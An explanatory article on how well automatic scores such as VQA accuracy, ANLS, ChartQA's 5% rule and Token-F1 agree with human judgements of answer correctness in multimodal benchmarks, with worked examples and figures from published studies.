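# Do text-similarity scores such as Token-F1, BERTScore and CIDEr track answer accuracy in multimodal benchmarks?

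## Free-form answers and what it means for a score to track accuracy

A multimodal benchmark is a fixed set of images, usually with questions attached, on which researchers compare AI models that take in both pictures and text. In visual question answering (VQA), the model receives an image and a question in ordinary language and replies in its own words. Marking replies by hand is slow, so most benchmarks use an automatic score, and many of these scores measure how closely the reply resembles an answer that a person wrote earlier. Token-F1 counts shared words, CIDEr compares short runs of words, and BERTScore compares the vectors that a language model assigns to words. A reply can resemble a correct answer without being correct, so researchers have tested how well these scores track accuracy, mainly by comparing them with human ratings.

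*Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) gives a notation for visual question answering. Each item has an image $i$, a question $q$ and a set $R$ of reference answers from human annotators. The model $f$ produces a candidate answer, $c = f(i, q)$. A reference-based score compares $c$ with $R$ and returns a number, often between 0 and 1, while a reference-free score compares $c$ with the image. The leaderboard figure is the average score over all items. In captioning, there is no question, and the references are whole descriptions of the image.

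Benchmarks differ in their images and in the answers they require. The long-standing benchmarks VQAv2 and GQA contain questions about everyday photographs that call for very short answers. *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets* (Ging, Bravo and Brox, 2024) reports that reference answers average 1.17 words in VQAv2, which has ten human answers per question, and 1.06 words in GQA, which has one. OK-VQA also uses photographs, but some of its questions require knowledge that isn't in the picture. TextVQA's questions are about writing that appears in a scene, such as a shop sign, DocVQA's are about scanned pages, and ChartQA's are about charts, where many answers are numbers. Captioning benchmarks such as COCO Captions compare a model's description with several that people wrote for the same photograph.

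### Counting right answers and judging them

The difficulty of marking an answer depends on its format. *NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues, 2026) combines several formats in one benchmark of 56,953 questions about brain scans. Just under half are yes/no questions, a third offer four options, and a fifth require free text. For the yes/no and four-option questions, a program extracts the choice and compares it with the key, so measuring accuracy only requires counting correct answers. For free text, the benchmark reports Token-F1 and exact match, which accepts only answers identical to the reference after light clean-up.

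Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), however, object to multiple choice in *CUS-QA*, a set of questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, because people who ask real questions don't supply a list of possible answers. Without that list, scoring is no longer a simple count of correct choices. Ging and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "dog" when the reference answer is "newfoundland dog". The model's answer is true but less specific than the annotator wanted, so whether to mark it correct is a matter of judgement.

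Longer answers are also harder to score. In one of Ging and colleagues' examples, the question was what a zebra is eating. BLIP-2, a vision-language model from 2023, answered "grass", while LLaVA, a more conversational model from the same year, answered "The zebra is eating grass in the field." Both answers are right, but only the shorter one resembles the reference. In another example, LLaVA named carrots and green beans where the reference had only carrots, so a grader has to decide how much credit to give a partly matching answer.

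A caption has no single fact to get right, and it can be true throughout but still leave out most of what matters. One remedy is to break the reference into small claims and count how many of them the description recovers. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark of videos of young children, uses this method. Human raters found that GPT-5 mini recovered 49.6% of the reference claims and Qwen3.5-27B recovered 24.7%. These percentages measure only completeness, because a description could recover every claim and still add several false ones.

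### Three meanings of "tracking accuracy"

The claim that a score tracks accuracy can mean three things. Answer-level agreement means that individual right answers get higher scores than individual wrong ones, which is necessary for using the score to find a model's mistakes. System-level agreement means that models' average scores rank them in the same order as human ratings do, which is necessary for a leaderboard. The third meaning is that gaps in score match gaps in accuracy, so that a model that scores five points higher also gets five more questions in a hundred right.

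A handful of statistics serve to check these claims:

- Spearman's correlation (ρ) turns two lists of numbers into ranks and measures how well the ranks line up. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order.
- Kendall's correlation (τ) goes through every pair of items. It takes the number of pairs in the same order on both lists, subtracts the number in opposite order, and divides by the number of pairs, with a correction for ties.
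- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs, usually pairs of models, that the score and the raters put in the same order. Without ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1.
- Point-biserial correlation relates a yes/no verdict to a number. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures how close points lie to a straight line, with "right" coded as 1 and "wrong" as 0. It is zero if right and wrong answers have the same average score.
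- Cohen's kappa (κ) compares two sets of verdicts and discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance.

Kappa (κ) can be much lower than raw agreement because it corrects for agreement by chance. Two expert raters in *Before Words, Beyond Speech* agreed on 83% of the claims they both marked, but κ was only 0.66. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the raters achieved 0.33 of the possible 0.50 above chance, which is 0.66.

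The table below uses invented numbers. Three models answer four questions each, and every cell gives the human verdict and then the automatic score.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Share right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right, 0.3 | right, 0.9 | right, 0.4 | wrong, 0.8 | 75% | 0.60 |
| B | right, 0.3 | right, 0.6 | wrong, 0.7 | wrong, 0.4 | 50% | 0.50 |
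| C | right, 0.5 | wrong, 0.2 | wrong, 0.6 | wrong, 0.3 | 25% | 0.40 |

The average scores rank A above B and B above C, the same order as the verdicts, so ρ, τ and pairwise accuracy are all 1. But the six right answers and the six wrong ones both average 0.50, so the point-biserial correlation is zero. If a user counts every score of 0.5 or more as "right", three right answers and three wrong ones pass, so the rule agrees with the raters on six answers out of twelve and κ is zero. Leads of 25 points in accuracy also shrink to 10 points in score. Correctness doesn't explain the perfect ordering, which could come from luck or from model A phrasing its answers, right or wrong, more like the annotators.

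Real scores are rarely this extreme, but the same pattern appears. On the image questions in CUS-QA, the word-overlap score ROUGE-L had an average system-level Spearman correlation of 0.76 with human verdicts on correctness, and an answer-level point-biserial correlation of 0.37. For BLEURT, a score trained on human ratings, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.45. The two levels use different statistics, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide. In machine translation, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) similarly reports correlations above 0.9 for the word-overlap score BLEU across whole systems, and below 0.5 for single segments of text.

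Much of this comes from how the two correlations are calculated. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses two grids, one of human ratings and one of automatic scores, each with a row per item and a column per model. System-level correlation averages each column and then correlates the averages. Sample-level correlation correlates the two grids row by row and then averages the results. With right/wrong verdicts, the correlation for Question 1 in the table is undefined because every model got it right. Averaging a column over thousands of questions cancels errors that affect all models alike, so a score can be poor at marking single answers and still rank models well.

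Averaging over more questions does not cancel errors caused by how a particular model writes. Ging and colleagues had people rate answers from BLIP-2, which averaged 1.6 words, and from LLaVA, which averaged 12.6. METEOR, a word-matching score that also credits synonyms, had a Pearson correlation with the ratings of 0.895 on BLIP-2's answers and 0.830 on LLaVA's. When the two sets were pooled, the correlation fell to 0.689. A score can therefore agree fairly well with human ratings within each model and still give an unfair comparison between models.

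The claim that gaps in a score match gaps in accuracy is the most demanding of the three, and a correlation is weak evidence for it. Abbasi and colleagues had two raters mark 291 free-text answers from three models and found a Spearman correlation of 0.74 between Token-F1 and the raters' verdicts. On anatomy questions, the average score was also close to the acceptance rate: the raters accepted 39.6% of the answers, and Token-F1 averaged 0.382. On reasoning questions, where the references are long descriptions, the raters accepted 27.6%, but Token-F1 averaged 0.010. The gap between the two kinds of question was therefore 12 points in the raters' verdicts and 37 points in Token-F1. Abbasi and colleagues chose the yes/no and multiple-choice results as their headline figure for this reason.

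Even when an automatic grader agrees with human reviewers on most answers, its errors can also fall mostly in one direction. For *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark about finding details in crowded scenes, three reviewers checked 1,800 answers that an automatic procedure had graded with the help of a language-model judge. The reviewers agreed with more than 95% of the grades in each of the six model runs. But 61 of the 64 disagreements were wrong answers marked right, and only 3 were right answers marked wrong, so reported accuracy was about three percentage points too high on average. If the excess is the same for every model, the ranking of the models and the gaps between their scores are still correct, although each score is too high.

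### Human ratings as the yardstick

All these comparisons take human judgement as the truth. For free text it is hard to see an alternative, since calling an answer right means that a competent person who knew the question and the image would accept it. Mañas and colleagues call human evaluation the most reliable method, but say it is costly and does not scale. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) describe it as the de facto standard in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of text scores.

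Human judgments of correctness, the standard for checking these scores, are not fully reliable. Mañas and colleagues had five crowdworkers judge whether each answer was correct, given the image and question. After they removed poor-quality work, agreement was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that handles any number of raters. They attributed the disagreement mostly to ambiguous questions and answers, so they scored an answer 1 if at least four raters accepted it, 0.5 if two or three did, and 0 otherwise. They also reviewed 400 answers that at least four raters had accepted but the standard string-matching score had mostly rejected, and judged the raters wrong in 8.25% of them.

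Ging and colleagues got an alpha of 0.93 from three raters per answer, but they gave them an easier task. They kept only questions on which at least four of the ten original annotators had given the same answer (nine of ten for yes/no questions), and they told raters to compare the answer with the reference and not to think about what the image might have looked like. Raters who work this way repeat any mistake in the reference. This also applies to the raters in NeuroQA, who were not clinicians and whose κ was 0.92. When two clinicians answered 100 of the benchmark's questions directly from the scans, their κ was 0.40. High agreement therefore shows that raters applied a rule consistently, but that rule may be narrower than whether the answer is true of the image.

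Measured accuracy also depends on the rule for counting an answer as right. Libovický and colleagues asked raters separately whether an answer was correct, entirely true, relevant and coherent. On English-language image questions about Slovakia, the best open-weight model they rated scored 19.5% when answers only had to be correct and 12.7% when they had to meet all four criteria. Raters agreed well on correctness overall (average κ of 0.84), but less on image questions about Czechia, where κ was 0.65 in Czech and 0.58 in English.

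Wei and Jia, in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021), point out that noise in the ratings keeps any score from correlating perfectly with them, and that a high correlation may be a chance result that a second round of ratings would not reproduce.

A high correlation is most likely to arise by chance when few models are compared. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), a study of models reading scientific figures, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.80 between human ratings and an automatic judge across four models. This means the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models. Four of the 24 possible orderings give a correlation of at least 0.80, so a random ordering would do so one time in six.

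The most careful work on this problem comes from translation and summarisation, but the same statistics apply to image benchmarks. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) measured how well BLEU correlated with human ratings in each group of four consecutively ranked German–English translation systems. The correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 for the top four. A few very bad systems can also inflate a score's correlation with human ratings, because almost any score will rate them low. On English–German, the score YiSi-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 over 22 systems, but −0.01 once Mathur and colleagues removed two outliers.

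Even with more systems, the correlation between a metric and human ratings can remain very uncertain. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) had 16 summarisation systems with 100 human-rated summaries each, and the 95% confidence interval for the Kendall correlation of one ROUGE score still ran from −0.09 to 0.84. When they looked only at pairs of systems within half a ROUGE point of each other, about the size of improvement that papers typically report, the correlation with human rankings was 0.08 in one dataset and zero in the other. They caution that few such pairs were available and that the human rankings themselves shifted when they resampled the rated summaries.

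## Exact match, VQA accuracy and other string rules

To calculate "accuracy", most visual question answering benchmarks normalize the model's answer, compare it as a string with the reference answers, and give credit for a match or near match. This comparison doesn't use the image or the meaning of the words, so it can mark down a correct answer for its spelling or length and give credit to a wrong one that looks like a reference.

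Exact match, the simplest rule, accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference after tidying. Most benchmarks use a less strict rule. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) lists the official ones: VQA accuracy for VQAv2 and TextVQA, an edit-distance score called ANLS for DocVQA and InfographicVQA, and a 5% numeric tolerance for ChartQA. *Keep Images in Sight* (November 2026), which studies models that receive long texts along with an image, uses the same rules for TextVQA, DocVQA and ChartQA.

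### VQA accuracy

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, introduced VQA accuracy together with a dataset of about 760,000 questions. They collected ten answers to each question from different crowdworkers, because several answers can be right ("white", "tan" and "off-white") and because people sometimes disagree. If $n$ annotators gave the same answer as the model, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\ 1\right).$$

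Before comparing answers, the program cleans up the model's answer and the human ones in the same way. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it converts text to lower case, removes "a", "an" and "the", turns number words into digits, restores missing apostrophes in contractions and replaces most punctuation with spaces. "Two dogs" therefore matches "2 dogs", but "dog" doesn't match "dogs" and "happy" doesn't match "joyful".

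The official score also includes an averaging step. A human annotator can only be compared with the other nine, so the program treats models the same way: it scores each answer ten times, leaving out a different annotator each time, and averages the results. Suppose two of the ten annotators gave the model's answer. In two of the ten rounds the program leaves out one of them, so one match remains and the score is 1/3. In the other eight rounds both matches remain and the score is 2/3. The average is

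$$\frac{2 \times \frac{1}{3} + 8 \times \frac{2}{3}}{10} = 0.60.$$

The same calculation gives 0.30 for one match, 0.90 for three, and 1 for four or more, so Ging and colleagues write the rule as $\min(1, 0.3n)$. Some accounts leave out the averaging. For example, *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of datasets and methods, gives 0.67 for an answer that two annotators chose.

The survey also found that the rule gives full marks to both "yes" and "no" on more than 13% of the dataset's yes/no questions, because more than three annotators gave each answer. A program that answered "yes" to every yes/no question would score 71%, which the survey compares with an ideal of about 50%. Agrawal and colleagues report that 58.83% of the human answers to these questions were "yes", so part of the excess comes from a real imbalance in the data. The other 12 points or so come from the credit the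 rule gives to minority answers.

On open questions, the rule is often too strict. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) reports that for 59% of "why" questions, no answer came from more than two annotators, so even the best possible answer scores 0.60. Agrawal and colleagues scored people by the same rule and found accuracies of 95.77% on yes/no questions, 83.30% overall and only 21.50% on "why" questions. The "why" score is presumably this low because people gave reasons in different words, not because most of their answers were wrong.

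Agrawal and colleagues considered softer scores but rejected them. Word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, often place "left" close to "right", and a benchmark has to tell them apart. Scores based on runs of words, such as BLEU, added little because 89.32% of the human answers were a single word. Exact matching also suited the models of the time. Later models compose their own sentences, but the best model in the 2015 paper chose from the 1,000 most common answers in the dataset, so it could only answer in words that annotators had already used.

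### ANLS, for text in images

Questions about writing in a picture raise another problem, because a model can find the right words but misread a letter. Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, proposed ANLS, short for average normalized Levenshtein similarity, to give partial credit in such cases. They introduced it with ST-VQA, a benchmark about signs, labels and other writing in photographs. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a normalized distance $NL$ between 0 and 1, and the similarity is

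$$s = \begin{cases} 1 - NL & \text{if } NL < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } NL \geq 0.5. \end{cases}$$

ANLS scores each question by the highest similarity between the answer and any of its references, then averages these scores over all questions. Biten and colleagues chose the cut-off because they reasoned that a model that gets half of the characters wrong has probably picked the wrong piece of text rather than misread the right one.

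*What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which exact match and ANLS differ sharply. Asked which airline a jet belonged to, a model answered "Air France", but the reference was "Airfrance". Exact match gives 0, because the clean-up doesn't delete spaces between words. ANLS first lowercases both strings, as *InfographicVQA* (2021) specifies. Deleting the space from "air france", which has ten characters including the space, then produces the reference, so the normalized distance is 1/10 and the score is 0.9, which seems fair.

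The same arithmetic is much less suitable when changing one or two characters changes the meaning. If the reference is "2016", the answer "2015" gets 0.75 because only one of its four characters is wrong. "South" gets 0.6 when the reference is "north". But "Stop sign" gets 0 when the reference is "stop", because five of its nine characters are extra. *Keep Images in Sight* warns that a higher ANLS does not necessarily mean more exact answers.

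ANLS and VQA accuracy can also give quite different scores for the same answers. *Spatially Aware Multimodal Transformers for TextVQA* (2020) reports that its best model scored 42.23% on VQA accuracy and 0.512 on ANLS, or 51.2%, on the ST-VQA validation questions. The choice of rule hardly affected the model's lead over a simpler version, which was 1.52 points on VQA accuracy and 1.3 points on ANLS.

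ANLS tracks accuracy poorly when the reference answers are long. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) applied it to CiteVQA, a benchmark whose English reference answers have a median length of 264 characters. Across 13 test conditions, ANLS ranged from 0.0 to 8.7 out of 100, while a language-model judge scored the same answers between 37 and 92. Qwen3.5-27B got 91.8 from the judge and 0.0 from ANLS in one condition, while Qwen3-VL-8B got 53.4 from the judge and 7.0 from ANLS in another. Removing the ANLS cut-off helped little, as the correlation between edit-distance similarity and the judge's scores across individual questions never exceeded 0.34.

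### The 5% rule for charts

Many answers about charts are numbers, and a reader often has to estimate them from the height of a bar. *ChartQA* (2022) therefore counts a numeric answer as right if it is within 5% of the reference, and requires an exact match for everything else. Its stated reason was to allow for small inaccuracies in programs that extract the data from a chart automatically. With $y$ as the reference and $\hat{y}$ as the model's answer, the condition is

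$$\frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{|y|} \leq 0.05.$$

Researchers usually call the resulting score relaxed accuracy. *ChartAgent* (2025) names about ten chart benchmarks and models that use the same tolerance, and *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (September 2026) still applied it to ChartQA.

Because the tolerance is 5 per cent of the reference answer, it grows with the number. If the reference is 52, an answer of 54 passes, but if a chart has 7 bars, the only whole number that passes is 7. The rule works worst for years. If the reference is 2015, every year from 1915 to 2115 counts as correct.

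*EvoChart* (2024) points out this flaw and, for its own questions, allows no error when the chart prints the value and 5% when the reader has to estimate it. *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps the 5% margin for most numbers, requires an exact match for years and uses ANLS for text answers. This stops wrong years from counting as correct, but the scoring of text answers now has the weaknesses of ANLS.

*ChartAttack* (2026), a study of deliberately misleading charts, found such false acceptances in its own data. It paired each correct answer with a misleading one, and in 306 of the 17,300 pairs (1.8%), the misleading answer still counted as correct under the 5% rule. In another 1,311 pairs, the misleading answer was between 5% and 10% away from the correct one, so a 10% rule would have accepted those too. The researchers prepared these answers themselves, so the figures don't show how often models get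 undeserved credit.

### The format of the answer

String rules also penalise answers in an unexpected format, and the effect can be larger than the difference between models. In *Pixtral 12B* (2024), the AI company Mistral scored the same ChartQA answers under several rules, each looser than the last. Under the strict rule, an answer such as "The answer is 6." could fail because the prompt had asked for "Final answer: 6". Qwen2-VL 7B scored 41.2% under the strict rule and 73.8% under the next loosest. Llama-3.2 11B rose from 14.8% to 78.5% under the loosest rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference. Mistral's own model, Pixtral, rose only from 81.8% to 82.0%.

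Pixtral's lead over Llama-3.2 11B was therefore 67 points under the strict rule and 3.5 under the loosest. Neither figure is a good measure of how well the models read charts, because the strict rule also penalizes failures to follow formatting instructions, and the loosest, as Mistral notes, would accept "6000" when the right answer is "6".

Mistral also compared its detailed prompts, which specify the answer format, with the vaguer ones in common use. On ChartQA, switching from a vague prompt to a detailed one raised GPT-4o's score from 58.0% to 85.1% and lowered Qwen2-VL 7B's from 83.4% to 41.2%. Qwen2-VL 7B therefore led GPT-4o by 25 points with the vague prompt and trailed it by 44 with the detailed one.

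### Acceptable answers among the official errors

Ye and colleagues ran the largest check of how often string rules reject acceptable answers. They tested four open-weight models (InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision) and two closed ones (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The six benchmarks were ST-VQA, TextVQA, DocVQA, InfographicVQA and the human-written and machine-generated parts of ChartQA. They instructed every model to answer in a single word or phrase, which should have helped its answers match.

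Ye and colleagues then used a language model, DeepSeek-Chat, to judge whether each of the 37,033 answers that the official scoring had marked wrong meant the same as a reference. The judge was given the question, the references and the answer, but not the image. To check the judge, human reviewers marked 570 of these answers. They agreed with 97.6% of the judge's acceptances, and the judge had accepted 95.5% of the answers that they considered acceptable (κ = 0.917). Ye and colleagues also repeated the whole audit with a second language model. Its verdicts matched the first model's on 89.5% of the answers, and the pattern across benchmarks was almost the same.

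The table gives the results. The correction is the number of percentage points a model gains when answers accepted by the judge count as right.

| Benchmark | Share of errors judged acceptable, open-weight models | Mean correction, open-weight models | Mean correction, closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | 28–48% | +9.2 | +8.7 |
| TextVQA | 21–32% | +4.9 | +5.0 |
| DocVQA | 19–46% | +2.4 | +3.5 |
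| InfographicVQA | 7–9% | +2.5 | +3.2 |
| ChartQA, human-written | 7–14% | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| ChartQA, machine-generated | 0–4% | +0.2 | +2.2 |

InternVL3 has the highest share of errors judged acceptable on ST-VQA, at 47.7%. A developer who reads its errors to learn what the model can't do will find that almost half of them are acceptable answers.

The ST-VQA result probably overstates the problem for anyone who uses that benchmark's own scoring rule, ANLS. Ye and colleagues mention ANLS only for DocVQA and InfographicVQA, so they appear to have scored ST-VQA by exact match, which gives no credit for near misses such as "Air France". ST-VQA is also by far the largest of the six benchmarks. A rough count from the published percentages suggests that it accounts for about four-fifths of the acceptable errors by open-weight models, so figures pooled across the benchmarks mostly reflect ST-VQA.

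These corrections hardly changed the order of the four open-weight models. It stayed the same on four benchmarks, and on TextVQA and DocVQA only two adjacent models, InternVL3 and Llama-3.2, changed places. Each swap leaves five of the six pairs of models in the same order, a Kendall correlation of 0.67. The swaps are also doubtful. After correction, InternVL3 leads on TextVQA by 87.5% to 87.4%, or about five questions in 5,000, and a few mistakes by the judge could reverse that.

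Small gaps between models are less reliable than the models' order, because the corrections differed between models. On ST-VQA, Gemma3 gained 10.8 points and Llama-3.2 gained 8.5, so Gemma3's lead grew from 1.4 points to 3.7. Ye and colleagues point out that the mean correction was larger than the smallest gap between neighbouring models on ST-VQA (9.2 points against 1.4), TextVQA (4.9 against 0.3) and DocVQA (2.4 against 0.5). That comparison alone doesn't show that the gaps are unreliable, since adding the same correction to every model would leave them unchanged.

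### Which answers the rules reject

Ye and colleagues sorted the questions by the kind of answer they require. Across the open-weight models, the share of official errors that the judge accepted varied by type:

- Lists and other answers with several parts had the highest share, 39.2%. One model wrote "Austria and Chile" where the reference listed the two countries separately.
- Text that the model reads from the image came next, at 36.4%. An example is "SEPTRA Suspension" for a medicine that the reference calls "SEPTRA".
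- Codes and other identifiers had a share of 21.4%. Asked where the women's gym was, a model wrote a full sentence that ended in "C-5", and the reference was just "C-5".
- Numbers, dates and yes/no answers had a share of 21.1%, with failures such as a sentence that contained the right year.

These differences fit the benchmark results. Numbers, dates and yes/no answers make up 86.4% of the machine-generated part of ChartQA, which has almost no acceptable errors, while reading questions make up 47.4% of TextVQA. Ye and colleagues conclude that instability depends on the type of answer and not just on the benchmark, but one of their comparisons gives this only limited support. Grouping questions by benchmark accounted for 5.0% of the variation in acceptable errors, splitting them into numbers and text accounted for 3.3%, and grouping them by answer type accounted for 2.4%. Answer type accounted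 for more than the other two groupings only in the variation in which results changed when the prompt changed, and its share there was just 1.8%.

For that test, Ye and colleagues wrote seven harmless variations of the prompt. Five reworded the instruction to answer briefly, and two changed only the text around the question. The share of questions whose answers switched between right and wrong ranged from 1.8%, for InternVL3 on machine-generated ChartQA questions, to 29.4%, for Gemma3 on InfographicVQA. Qwen2.5-VL varied even more, scoring 89.2% on TextVQA when asked to "Give only the final short answer" and 25.8% when asked for "a brief, exact answer", because the second request made it write at length.

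A new prompt can also change what the model answers, so not all of these switches are failures of the scoring. Some came from incomplete lists of reference answers. Ye and colleagues found that many of their saved results lacked some of the accepted answers. The two changes to the surrounding text lowered scores by 4.7 points on average with the incomplete lists but raised them by 0.5 with the complete ones, so much of the apparent drop came from missing references.

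Simple text processing can fix some false rejections. Ye and colleagues wrote fixed rules that strip extra words from a model's answer, for example reducing a sentence about seven sources to "7", and other rules that add equivalent forms of each reference. Across the open-weight results, changing only the answers raised accuracy by 0.26 points, changing only the references raised it by 1.06, and doing both raised it by 1.34. The combined rules recovered 17.44% of the false rejections that the judge had identified and turned only four right answers into wrong ones. Applying them took about 45 seconds on an 80-core CPU, without rerunning the models.

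The other 82.56% involve paraphrases, alternative names and rearranged phrases, which fixed rules can't easily match. The repair may also mark some wrong answers as correct. The published percentages imply that it accepted roughly 2,240 answers that had counted as errors, and the judge had approved only about 2,000 of them.

### Errors that the audit could not find

There is less evidence for the closed models than for the open-weight ones. Ye and colleagues tested the closed models on samples of 500 questions from ST-VQA and TextVQA and 200 from each of the other datasets. The judge accepted 77.8% of GPT-5.4's DocVQA errors, but that is seven out of only nine. The model's ST-VQA correction is better supported, at 9.4 points with a 95% confidence interval of 7.0 to 12.0.

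A larger limitation, which affects all six models, is that Ye and colleagues audited only answers that the official scoring had marked wrong. Their corrections could only raise scores, and the corrected scores may be too high because wrong answers marked as right were not checked. The audit of *VisualNeedle* checked for both kinds of error and found mostly wrong answers accepted as right. However, that benchmark sends every answer that fails exact match to a language-model judge, so its scoring errors are weak evidence of how often a string rule alone accepts wrong answers.

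When a reference answer is wrong, any string rule, even exact match, gives credit to a model that repeats the mistake and none to a model that answers correctly. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) used an automated procedure to look for faults in MMLongBenchDoc, a benchmark of questions about long documents. The procedure flagged 342 items, and after checking them by hand, the researchers changed the question or answer in 251 and removed 16. Ten questions belonged to a different document, including one about health effects in India and Thailand that was paired with a document about digital marketing.

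## Token-F1: counting shared words

Exact match gives no credit to an answer that differs from the reference by one word. Token-F1 gives partial credit, based on how many words the answer and reference share. It became a standard score for question answering through *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark in which models answer questions about Wikipedia passages by copying part of the text. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a question-answering system from 1999.

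The calculation has five steps:

1. Convert the candidate and the reference to lower case, and remove punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".
2. Split both into words, or "tokens".
3. Count the words they share, $o$. A repeated word counts twice only if it appears twice in both.
4. Divide $o$ by the number of words in the candidate, $|c|$, to get precision ($P$), and by the number in the reference, $|r|$, to get recall ($R$). F1 is their harmonic mean.
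5. If there are several references, keep the highest F1.

The benchmark's score is the average over all questions. The formula in step 4 simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2o}{|c|+|r|},$$

so the score depends on only three counts. The order of the words and their meaning play no part.

Partial credit suited SQuAD because people often disagreed about where an answer should begin and end. When one person's answers were scored against other people's, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair scores 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1. But two right answers usually had words in common because everyone was copying from the same passage, whereas a model that describes an image has no passage to copy from.

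### Right answers that score below wrong ones

The invented examples below show how Token-F1 scores answers about images. Precision and recall are written as fractions to show the word counts.

| Reference | Answer | Verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog is on the left | the dog is on the right | wrong | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| the dog is on the left | left | right | 1/1 | 1/4 | 0.40 |
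| left | it is on the left side of the picture | right | 1/7 | 1/1 | 0.25 |
| the man is wearing a hat | the man is not wearing a hat | wrong | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0.89 |
| the dog is chasing the cat | the cat is chasing the dog | wrong | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1.00 |

All three wrong answers score higher than both right ones. One reason is that Token-F1 gives every word the same weight, including numbers, colours and "not". In the first reference, only "left" answers the question, but it counts no more than "is". The problem gets worse as sentences get longer. If two sentences of $n$ words differ in one word, F1 is $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.75 for four words and 0.90 for ten.

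The other reason is length. If the reference is one word and a correct answer has $n$ words including that one, F1 is $2/(n+1)$, so an answer of more than three words scores below 0.5. A correct answer of 12 words, about the average length of LLaVA's answers in Ging and colleagues' study, gets 0.15. Short correct answers also lose points when the reference is long.

*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's Token-F1 score varied with the answering prompt on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. The model averaged 18.7% with one prompt, 36.1% with a second and 52.9% with a third that asked for terse answers. The researchers attribute the 34-point range entirely to answer length.

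The clean-up can also change the score. The same paper gives "The country is Sweden" a score of 0.40 against "Sweden", which counts "the" as a word. Under SQuAD's rules, which drop articles, the score would be 0.50. *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which "tip A" scores 0.66 against the right answer, "tip B". Sharing one word out of two should give 0.50, but the score would be 0.66 if the program deleted the "A" as an article, leaving only "tip". Token-F1 scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

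### Older tests against human ratings

The most direct tests of Token-F1 date from 2019 to 2023 and cover only text-based question answering. The models they tested are long out of date, but the Token-F1 formula hasn't changed.

Chen and colleagues tested Token-F1 on ROPES, a dataset whose questions usually offer two possible answers with similar wording, as in the "tip A" example. Two of the researchers rated 500 answers from 1 to 5 for how well each captured the reference. F1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with the ratings. This is a hard test, because they had removed every answer that matched the reference exactly, and about 400 of the remaining answers got the lowest rating.

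Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of answers to SQuAD questions, again leaving out exact matches. Raters saw the question, passage, reference answer and candidate answer. They accepted a candidate if it conveyed at least as much relevant information as the reference and added nothing misleading or excessive. On the test examples, rejecting every answer would have matched the raters' judgments 54.7% of the time. Accepting answers with an F1 of at least 0.5 matched them 76.0% of the time, and a threshold tuned on other examples raised this to 82.9%.

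Some of the disagreements show problems that a different threshold can't fix. "Napoleon" scored 0 against "Napoleon's", and "0.5–1.4 m" scored 0 against "50–140 cm". "P is not equal to NP" scored over 0.8 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim. F1 is also symmetric, so leaving out an important word lowers the score as much as adding a helpful one.

Bulian and colleagues also argue that F1 only appears to be a gradual scale. Most answers that were completely different from the reference shared no words with it. But acceptable answers made up a sizeable share of every score band above zero, so an answer that scores 0.6 is not twice as correct as one that scores 0.3.

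The averages for whole systems were much closer to the human verdicts. Raters' judgements put the accuracy of BiDAF, XLNet and Luke at 83.3%, 96.7% and 96.8%, and their F1 scores were 80.8%, 94.2% and 95.0%. Both measures ranked the systems in the same order, but F1 put Luke 0.8 points ahead of XLNet, while the raters' verdicts put them almost level. F1 also fell by around 7.5 points for each system when each question had one reference answer instead of about three. A multimodal benchmark with one reference answer per question, such as GQA, has no other references that might match an unusually worded correct answer.

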